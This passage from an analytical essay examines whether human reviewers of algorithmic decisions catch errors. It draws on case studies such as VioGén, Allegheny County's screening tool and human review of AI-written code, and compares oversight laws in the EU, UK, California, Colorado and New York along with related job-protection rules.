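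Officers did have dangerous cases to catch. From 2007 to 2016, 94 women were killed after reporting their partners, and VioGén had put 64 of them in its two lowest risk levels. Yet only about 0.01% of cases at the lowest level ended in a killing, compared with 0.32% at the high-risk end. An officer who raised the level in 10,000 of the lowest-risk cases might reach one woman who would otherwise have been killed. Officers may have left so many scores unchanged partly because they had little to help them identify such a case. Less serious attacks are much more common, and officers may be better at anticipating them.

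Officers also exercise much of their judgment before the computer produces a score. They have to decide whether a man's jealousy counts as extreme, and whether to believe his account or a neighbour's. An officer who does this well prevents errors in the score, but the 95% figure doesn't measure that work.

Research from the Covid-19 pandemic is better evidence for Eticas's concern. It found that officers relied more on the automatic result as their workload grew. If the tool had not improved over that period, the most likely explanation is that busy officers checked less.

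*Automating (In)Justice*, by Eticas, makes a similar argument about RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff change fewer than 5% of RisCanvi's results, which the paper treats as a sign of missing human intervention. More tellingly, it finds that the professionals who use RisCanvi often don't fully understand how it works and have limited influence over its results. They therefore fall short on the skill and power needed for oversight, whatever the override rate.

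Spain has since replaced VioGén with a new version under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on June 30, 2025. The order abolished the lowest risk level, "no appreciable risk", because serious attacks sometimes followed that assessment, and kept the other four. Officers still may not lower the result, but they may raise it based on signs the form does not cover. They have up to 72 hours to complete the first assessment. The order instructs them to check their entries against several sources and to mark as few answers as possible "not known".

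The new system was still in use in May 2026, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos estadísticos* (2026). Outsiders have had little chance to judge how well it works with its human reviewers. A New York Times investigation of the earlier version, reposted by the AI Incident Database, found that the government had refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm.

### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

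A software fault in Pennsylvania produced much better evidence. Call workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records on the family to score each report from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it marked the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

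The county later found that the tool had calculated some of its inputs wrongly, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. The fault had introduced errors into real work without anyone knowing, which researchers could not ethically have done on purpose.

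Workers declined to investigate 43% of the cases that were marked mandatory but would not have been under the correct score, compared with 34% of all cases marked mandatory. They did so even though each rejection required a supervisor's approval.

This result is modest on its own. Workers still followed more than half of the wrong flags, and some of the difference could come from a general tendency to reject flags. Some cases with flags that were wrong by the tool's own standard could also have deserved investigation for other reasons.

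The call workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and only about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. The call workers had picked out the more serious cases even though the displayed scores were similar. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

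De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. Workers heard what the caller had said and had time to look up the family's records, which still contained the correct information when the score was wrong. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they were free to disagree with it. The study couldn't separate the effects of these factors.

| Reviewer | Information besides the computer's result | What the reviewer could do | How often the reviewer accepted the result |
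|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna doctor | None, if the file stayed closed | Sign the denial | Not published |
| Polish clerk | Interview with the unemployed person | Change the profile | Varied from clerk to clerk |
| Spanish police officer | The woman's account and other evidence | Raise the risk level | 95% of cases, in a 2014 study |
| Allegheny call worker | The call and the original records | Overrule the tool, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | 66% of "mandatory" cases |

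Correct information alone probably doesn't explain the result. The students in Skitka's flight simulations also had accurate gauges but still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. The call workers had more experience and more time than those students, and a real child could suffer if they were wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* also suggests that training helps, since its West Point participants wrongly followed the AI aid less often than the general public, although the two groups differed in other ways.

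The Allegheny fault was also relatively easy to catch, because workers could see the right data on another screen. It would be harder for them to notice that a model gave too much weight to a correct fact. The workers in the study had learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired after the county adopted the tool would do as well. If they don't, the county could keep the same procedure and still lose much of the oversight as its older workers retire.

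The county has since fixed the fault. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. Discrimination would be a different kind of problem from a displayed score that doesn't match the records, and call workers might not be able to spot it by reviewing one family at a time.

### Reviewing code written with AI

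Software companies have a similar review step, although usually no law requires it. A programmer proposes a code change, called a pull request, and a colleague checks it before it is added. AI tools can now write these changes much faster than colleagues can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

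The number of changes at the company grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI tools reviewed about 84% of changes, up from about 19%.

Combining these percentages with the growth in volume shows what happened to the amount of human review:

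| Type of human review | Per 100 changes at the start | Per 310 changes at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | about 146 |
| No human review | 11 | about 99 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but silent approvals nearly tripled, and the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. A silent approval leaves no evidence that anyone examined the change, though it isn't necessarily careless, since a good reviewer may have nothing to add.

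The software company could let changes through without human review, and late in the study it began to approve some automatically. Cigna needed a doctor's signature for each denial, so it had doctors sign without reading the claims. If a rule had required a person to approve every change at the software company, many of the 99 unreviewed changes would probably have become silent approvals. The company's records would then have shown 100% human review, making it harder for managers to tell which changes nobody had examined.

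Reviewers did not accept AI-written code changes more readily than other changes. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the accepted changes people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although one would expect projects to check newcomers more carefully.

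*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 accepted software changes per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. A few very productive people may account for much of this gap, since it disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. Among the heaviest AI users, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate dropped below 30%. But it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

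Less human review did not lead to an increase in visible failures at the company studied by He and colleagues. The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to follow them within two weeks with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The human reviewers may have caught few of the errors that make a team undo a change. Alternatively, the AI reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch, or the AI tools may have made fewer of them. The company may also have labelled mostly safer changes as AI-written. Reverts are a crude measure, because a serious security flaw can stay in the code for years before anyone notices it.

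However, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while all changes rose 1.8-fold. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code. Human review is also meant to ensure that somebody besides the author understands the code, which neither figure measures.

A company could find out what its human reviewers add by randomly choosing some code changes for full human review, leaving the rest to AI reviewers, and counting the faults that turn up in each group over the following year. The human reviews would be expensive, but would cost far less than reviewing every change this way.

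## What AI laws require of a human reviewer

Several laws now describe the person who is supposed to check the results when lenders, employers and public agencies use software to make decisions about people. These organizations therefore have less freedom than a software company, which can decide for itself how carefully people check its code.

The laws differ in when a human reviewer has to act. Data protection laws in Europe, Britain and California restrict decisions made without real human involvement. Colorado lets people ask for a review after they have been refused. The EU's AI Act requires someone to oversee the system as a whole.

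| Law | Applies from | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | A capable person, or else limits on automation | Data protection authorities and courts |
| UK *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* | February 5, 2026 | "Meaningful" involvement, or else a person on request | The data protection regulator and courts |
| California privacy rules | January 1, 2027 | A capable person who analyzes the case, or else an opt-out or appeal | The state privacy agency and attorney general |
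| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | A capable person, on request, after a bad outcome | The attorney general |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | Capable people overseeing the system, and two to confirm a biometric match | Usually the developer first, then national authorities |

None of these laws requires a result, in the sense of a minimum catch rate.

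### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them, such as loan refusals, if those decisions are "based solely on automated processing". An organization may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

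The word "solely" seems to let an organization avoid the rule by having an employee press a button. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). Under the guidelines, an organization can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and an employee who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements cover three of the four conditions for real oversight fairly well, though they include no minimum time for a review. The guidelines also don't address whether the reviewer has any reason to disagree with the computer.

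The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in its SCHUFA judgment of December 7, 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused one applicant a loan, SCHUFA disclosed the applicant's score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The referring German court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

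The Court of Justice ruled that producing the credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would have had nobody to turn to, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and the agency that did could deny having made a decision.

This ruling's test is how closely outcomes follow the score, which is harder to fake than a signature. But the test has the same weakness as an override rate, because a bank using a very accurate score might follow it nearly every time even after reading each file carefully. The Court also set no threshold for "strongly".

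### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this part of it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to predict something about a person. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that decide whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. The National Law Review said that more guidance on the word was expected.

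An organization that fails the test faces milder consequences than it would in the EU. It can usually still automate the decision, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must inform the person and let them make their case, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The law doesn't say that this intervention must be "meaningful", so a court may have to decide whether a brief look at the complaint is enough.

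The Act lets the police withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement, so a suspect could get a proper review without ever hearing about it.

The standard for the intelligence services is much lower. Their decisions don't count as entirely automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". This part of the law therefore seems to allow nominal review, in which an officer has that opportunity but never uses it.

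### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on both the developers of high-risk systems and the organizations that use them. High-risk systems include most that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Article 14, summarized in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the developer to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

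On paper, the Act covers the ability to see a fault, the skill to judge it and the power to act better than the GDPR does. "Support" could include enough time, though the Act sets no minimum. The Act is weakest on the overseer's reasons to act. Its main provision on this is that the system must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness gives little protection. In Skitka's flight simulations, an on-screen reminder to check the automated aid made no difference.

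The Act also doesn't generally require a person to review each decision. A bank could appoint a trained team to watch the overall pattern of decisions and stop the system if something looked wrong, without anyone reading each refusal. This might be better oversight than having a clerk spend ten seconds on each file, because the team could notice that refusals had doubled in one district, which no single file would show. The bank would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR for each refusal.

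The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Before anyone acts on a match, *Article 14* requires that at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority verify it separately. The two can belong to the same organization, and one can be the system's operator, according to a recital (an explanatory note in the Act's preamble) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

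The second person adds much less if they tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. Some repetition is likely even if they sit in different rooms, because both are comparing the same two faces, and a chance resemblance may fool them both. The rule also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of true matches and their errors are independent, the pair will reject 19%.

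EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are among the most likely uses of the technology, and the ones where a false match could lead to an arrest.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In July, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. As of December 2026, no organization in the EU has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26.

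Even after those dates, developers of most stand-alone systems outside biometrics will assess their own compliance. National authorities can investigate later, but the Act doesn't require anyone to report how many errors the overseers catch. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that AI governance specialists warn against treating human oversight as a catchall for managing risk.

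### California

Rules from California's privacy agency apply from January 1, 2027. They cover technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer to understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently as a result.

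The second requirement is stricter than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act on ordinary decisions, because it concerns what the reviewer does with each case. A skilled reviewer with full authority fails it if they don't look at the file.

The rules don't apply to a business whose reviewers pass the test. Otherwise, the business must tell people in advance that it uses the technology. It must also let them opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, though there are exceptions, including one for some hiring and admissions tools. Small businesses are mostly exempt.

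This gives a business equally good reasons to employ real reviewers and to describe nominal ones as real. Applicants can't easily tell the difference, because a business that wrongly decides its reviewers meet the legal standard sends no notice, and the people it turns down may never learn that software was involved.

### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, never put it into effect, and replaced it in May 2026. The new law starts on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

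Of these laws, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a reviewer in the most detail. "Meaningful human review" requires a trained person with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it, and not "default to the system output".

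That last clause comes closest to requiring a result, because it is about how the reviewer reaches a decision. It will be hard to enforce, since a reviewer can agree with the software often without defaulting to it.

The duty to provide such a reviewer is much narrower than the definition. A business must provide a review only if someone has had an adverse outcome and asks for one, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law also largely exempts businesses covered by the federal health-privacy law, including health insurers, so a patient in Colorado couldn't use the law to get a review of a denial like Cigna's.

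Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, a business usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. For the first year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two working days a week, to supervise lenders, landlords, employers and colleges across the state.

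The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by January 1. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), went well beyond the statute. Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Automated tools could not assist with the review, and managers could not steer it or retaliate. A business that refused a review as commercially unreasonable would have to prove that claim with specific evidence.

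The August draft also defined a meaningful review as one that "could change" the adverse outcome, and treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. A reversal shows that the reviewer had power and used it, but the reviewer may have been wrong, and a business could produce some reversals just to look good.

The department revised the draft in October, and much of the debate since has been about when software counts as having influenced a decision. The revised draft presumes that it did if the software's output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision matched it. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips gives the example of a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list.

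The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objects that this presumption confuses correlation with causation (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber argues that a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption, so a business would have less reason to pay for human review.

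A reviewer's agreement with the output proves little by itself, but the business can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Without the presumption, applicants would have to prove what the reviewer was thinking, using records that the business holds. Crenshaw's argument that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override is weaker, because the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output.

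Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, made the more practical suggestion in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that businesses record what their reviewers considered. The attorney general could then check whether a reviewer had opened the evidence, which a record of the decision alone doesn't show.

### A clerk who clicks "approve"

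Suppose a lender's software scores each loan applicant out of 100 and recommends refusing anyone below 60. A clerk sees the applicant's name and score and the software's recommendation, but not the application. The clerk is allowed to disagree, but clicks "approve" on a recommendation about every ten seconds. One of those clicks confirms the refusal of a man who scored 52.

Under the GDPR, the clerk's click doesn't count as human involvement because the clerk hasn't considered the relevant data. The refusal is therefore solely automated, and the lender needs one of the three legal grounds for it. If the score came from an outside agency, the agency has probably made an automated decision too, under the SCHUFA judgment.

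In the UK, the reviewer's click probably doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, because the decision rests almost entirely on profiling, but no regulation settles the point. The lender can keep making decisions this way if it informs the applicant and provides human intervention on request.

In California, the click doesn't count, because the clerk analyzed nothing besides the score. But the rules may not help the applicant, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial-privacy law, and that probably includes most of an ordinary loan application.

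In Colorado, the click isn't a meaningful human review, but the lender doesn't have to provide one yet. Under the October draft, the law would presume that the score influenced the refusal, and a ten-second review without the file would not rebut that presumption. The lender would have to explain the decision within 30 days and, if the applicant asked, provide a meaningful human review where commercially reasonable. An applicant who scored 70 and got a loan would not have these rights.

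The EU AI Act's oversight requirements won't apply to the lender until December 2027, and even then they won't determine whether the clerk's click counts as human oversight. The lender would have to show that it had assigned capable people to oversee the system. An untrained clerk who can't see the applications would not qualify, but the lender could assign someone else to oversee the system and let the clerk keep clicking.

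Now suppose the lender trains the clerk, gives the clerk access to the files and allows ten minutes for each. The clerk would probably count as a real reviewer under all of these laws. If the software got 50 of every 1,000 applicants wrong and the clerk corrected two of those errors, the catch rate would be 4%, and the lender could still be complying.

### Green's argument against oversight mandates

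Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks laws like these can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. His argument can be set out in four steps:

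1. These policies protect people only if reviewers can catch the software's errors.
2. The evidence suggests that reviewers can't do this reliably. They follow wrong outputs and override correct ones, and explaining the software to them often doesn't help.
3. The promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt software that would otherwise look too flawed or too controversial.
4. When the software does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

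Green concludes that the policies requiring human review create a false sense of security and may leave people worse off than if nobody had promised them a reviewer.

Many experiments support the second step, but it has exceptions. Allegheny County's call workers, for example, caught many scores that were too low. Green needs only the weaker claim that legislators can't assume reviewers will succeed, and the mixed record supports that.

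The third step is harder to establish because it depends on what an agency would have done without the promise of oversight. *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, fits the pattern. The court let judges consult a commercial risk score in sentencing, although the vendor kept its workings secret. It did so partly because the score would not determine the sentence and judges could disregard it. In the SCHUFA judgment, by contrast, the Court of Justice looked past the banks' formal role and treated the score as the decision.

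In Britain and California, a business that involves a person in the way the law specifies escapes some or all of the rules, so it gains directly from appearing to have a capable reviewer. A business has less to gain in Colorado, where a person's involvement exempts a decision from the law only if the business can show that the software didn't materially influence it.

The fourth step is what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Lawmakers can limit this without abolishing the reviewer's role. In discrimination cases, Colorado's law divides fault between the developer and the business using the software, and generally voids contract terms that would make one cover the other's liability. The law doesn't stop an employer from dismissing the clerk, but it makes it harder for either company to pass its legal responsibility to the other.

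Green proposes to replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Green wrote about governments, but a similar rule could apply to the lender in the clerk example. Before launch, the lender would give clerks applications with known right answers, some with wrong scores, and measure how many of the wrong scores they corrected. It would then discover a 4% catch rate before anyone was affected, and would have to improve the job, improve the software or stop relying on the clerk as a safeguard.

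This would be expensive, and a small agency might struggle to run a good experiment. The organization that wants the software would also produce much of the evidence, which is why the public review matters. Clerks who know they are in a test may work harder than they will a year later, so the lender would need to repeat the test.

### Replies to Green

One reply is that a review can serve purposes other than catching errors. An applicant may want to be heard, and to know that a particular person is answerable for the decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price include protecting people's dignity among the reasons for putting a human in an automated system. This is a good argument for the reviews in Colorado and under the GDPR, where the person affected can give their side. It doesn't justify the clerk's review in the example, because the applicant never meets the clerk. It is also limited, because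 many people would resent a sympathetic hearing that could never change the result.

Another reply is that a review may fail just because the reviewer's job is badly designed. Allegheny's call workers had independent information, experience and the freedom to disagree, and other employers could copy those conditions. Green could accept this, since his proposal allows human oversight that is supported by evidence. The remaining disagreement is about who bears the risk while nobody knows whether a design works. Under current laws, the people the software assesses bear most of it.

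The most practical reply is that a human reviewer may be the only check available. No country is about to require public approval of every algorithm that affects people's lives, and most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are a year or more away. Until then, Article 22 is one of the few rules that let Europeans contest an automated refusal, and repealing it would not make Green's alternative more likely. Requiring a reviewer can also slow an organization down, because people are expensive.

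But a reviewer slows the process only if the review takes time, and Cigna's doctors signed denials so quickly that they barely slowed it. The reply therefore supports laws that specify what the reviewer must examine, such as Colorado's, more than laws that merely require a human reviewer.

Green's strongest point still holds despite these replies, and lawmakers could act on it without abolishing the reviewer. They could keep the right to a human review and also require organizations to test whether their reviewers catch errors, though none of the five laws clearly does both.

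### Calls to keep humans in control

Political appeals for human control are much vaguer than the laws. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham urged countries to agree that people must always remain in control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI.

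Burnham worried mainly about AI that improves itself without human direction. Human oversight of such AI raises the same questions as a clerk's review of loan refusals, though the two cases are very different. An engineer who approves a new AI system's plan for training its successor also needs the ability to spot a fault in the plan, time to study it, the power to stop the work and a reason to do so. A commitment to human oversight doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, so governments could sign one and then satisfy it with an engineer who approves everything.

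Independent checks could be the more useful part of the compact if they included testing the overseers. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated UK AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). His ministers could act without a new bill, because the 2025 Act already lets them specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement in decisions about individuals.

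## Rules that protect the reviewer's job

A reviewer can spot an error, have the power to correct it, and still let it through for fear of annoying the employer. The GDPR and the EU's AI Act do little about that fear. A few other rules deal directly with the reviewer's employment, some by protecting the person who objects to the machine and others by protecting the number of jobs.

### New York's LOADinG Act

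The New York State Assembly's *legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), known as the LOADinG Act, combined oversight with job protection. It barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public benefits, or to make decisions that materially affect people's rights, safety or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to change its decisions.

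The rule covered reviewers' skill and authority but set no minimum time for a review. Agencies also had to assess each system at least every two years and test it for accuracy and bias. At least one reviewer had to sign the assessment, but nobody had to test whether the reviewers caught errors.

The same law barred agencies from using an automated system in a way that caused employees to lose their jobs, hours or pay. Agencies also could not transfer to a system employees' existing duties or future duties that employees would ordinarily perform.

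These protections covered state employees in general. If a manager punished a reviewer for overriding the software, the reviewer would have had to rely on other rules, such as the older civil service law that entitles many permanent employees to a hearing before dismissal.

The ban on transferring duties could protect the public better than a review would, because a caseworker who still makes the decision has to look at the case. But a caseworker can officially keep the task and copy whatever the software recommends.

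### How the review requirement disappeared

The review requirement never took effect. *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a critical history from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, covers four versions of the law.

| Signed | Human review | Job protections |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Required at state agencies, starting a year later | State employees' existing and future duties |
| February 2025 | Deleted | State employees' existing duties only |
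| December 2025 | Partly restored for all government agencies, starting a year later | Extended to schools and public universities |
| February 2026 | Deleted again | Extended to counties, cities, towns and other local employers |

In the New York State Assembly's text of the first amendment, legislators struck out the definition of human review and the duty to provide it, and moved most of the job protections into the civil service law. The New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the state technology law, the education law* (2025) restored the definition but still did not clearly make review a condition of using the software. It required an impact assessment for tools "permitted" under another section with human review, but that section only required agencies to publish a list of their tools.

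The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the state technology law, the education law* (2026) repealed those provisions before they took effect. The remaining provisions protect employees of nearly every public employer in the state until July 1, 2028. Outside New York City, municipal governments and school districts alone had about 452,000 full-time workers in 2022. A separate state AI policy does require human oversight, but an April 2025 audit cited by the Manhattan Institute found that the state had no process for monitoring compliance with that requirement.

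Public-employee unions had argued for both human oversight and job protection. The Empire Center, another critic, describes the Public Employees Federation as insisting on a continued need for human oversight of AI. The union at the City University of New York said plainly that the amended law would protect jobs there. The rule that protected jobs (the interest of Yandle's "bootleggers") outlasted the rule justified by the public interest (the cause of his "Baptists").

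That doesn't show the unions traded the review away. The governor and legislative leaders negotiated the amendments in private, and the sponsor's memo on the first one called some of the original requirements unnecessarily burdensome. New York State United Teachers (2025) backed the bill that restored human review, arguing that people should make decisions that could alter the lives of those they serve. The union's memo also claimed that the February 2025 amendment had required human review, but the amendment had removed that requirement.

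The effects are still unclear. The Manhattan Institute predicts that agencies will confine AI to minor tasks, because the ban on transferring duties applies even if nobody loses a job or any pay. But the institute found no formal disputes under the law so far, though such cases often stay private until they are decided. The law covers only AI systems that directly affect the public, so a program that helps an employee draft letters might fall outside it.

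### The EU's protection for people who override

Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to assign work, set pay and suspend workers' accounts. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires these companies to employ enough people to oversee such decisions. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override the algorithm, as well as protection from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing their job.

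This protection addresses the overseer's reasons to act, which the AI Act's oversight duties mostly don't cover. A company that disciplined an overseer for reinstating too many drivers would break the rule even if it immediately hired someone else for the same post.

The directive also requires the company to evaluate, together with workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect workers at least every two years. If the company finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of somebody's rights, it must take steps to prevent such decisions, which can mean changing the system or switching it off. The evaluation could reveal a pattern that no overseer would notice in a single case.

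The job protection has some gaps, however:

- **Who it covers:** A human being must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and a contact person must be available to explain automated decisions. The directive gives explicit protection from dismissal only to people in charge of oversight and evaluation, so a company might argue that these other employees don't have it.
- **Who has to prove what:** If a courier shows facts suggesting that a company fired them for using their rights under the directive, the company must generally prove that it had another reason. The directive doesn't extend this advantage to overseers.
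- **How many overseers there are:** The company needs "sufficient human resources", but the directive doesn't set a number of overseers or a maximum caseload.

Suppose a company dismisses an overseer who has reinstated 40 drivers, and says that the overseer was often late. The overseer might have to prove that the reinstatements were the real reason, even though the company holds most of the evidence. The directive allows governments to address this problem by adopting stronger protections.

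Only four of the 27 EU countries adopted even the basic protections by the December 2, 2026 deadline, Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law, and about ten countries had finished consultations or published plans.

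A directive binds governments, so overseers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country passes its own law. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). It will take years to learn whether protected overseers correct more of the decisions made about these workers.

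### One worker for each crane

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts won a contract that protects jobs, and they did not present it as a safeguard against machine errors. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), struck for three days in 2024, and automation was the most contentious issue in the talks. Fortune (2025) reports that nearly 99% of voting members approved the resulting contract, which raises pay by 62% over six years. The contract runs until September 30, 2030, and the International Longshoremen's Association (2025) announced that it "protects current ILA jobs".

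The dispute over cranes was mainly about semi-automated ones, which do part of the work of moving containers around the yard without an operator. According to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*, the contract requires at least one ILA worker for each yard crane of the two main types. That worker may operate the crane remotely but must oversee the whole handling process. The contract also forbids remote control of the larger cranes that load and unload ships, and bars AI from clerical work.

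The contract therefore creates an oversight role, although the union's main aim was to protect jobs. If one person could safely watch four yard cranes, the rule would keep three extra workers. Those workers might still improve safety, since a person watching one crane can give it more attention than a person watching four. But a person watching a single crane that rarely fails may stop paying attention. Comparing accident and damage rates at terminals with different numbers of cranes per operator would help show which effect is larger.

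The employers can still automate. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* says that if the two sides can't agree on a new technology, the dispute goes to arbitration. It predicts that the contract will prevent fully automated trucks and cranes like those used at one terminal in Long Beach, California, but warns that semi-automated equipment still threatens jobs.

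Crootof, Kaminski and Price object to job protection disguised as error correction, because the disguise hides the alternatives. The dockworkers' contract mostly avoids that problem, because employers know they are paying for jobs and can decide whether six years without a strike is worth the cost.

### Does a secure job improve oversight?

Job security may give reviewers more reason to object, since their employer can't dismiss them for it, but less reason to look for errors. These can both be true because a reviewer has to notice an error and then act on it.

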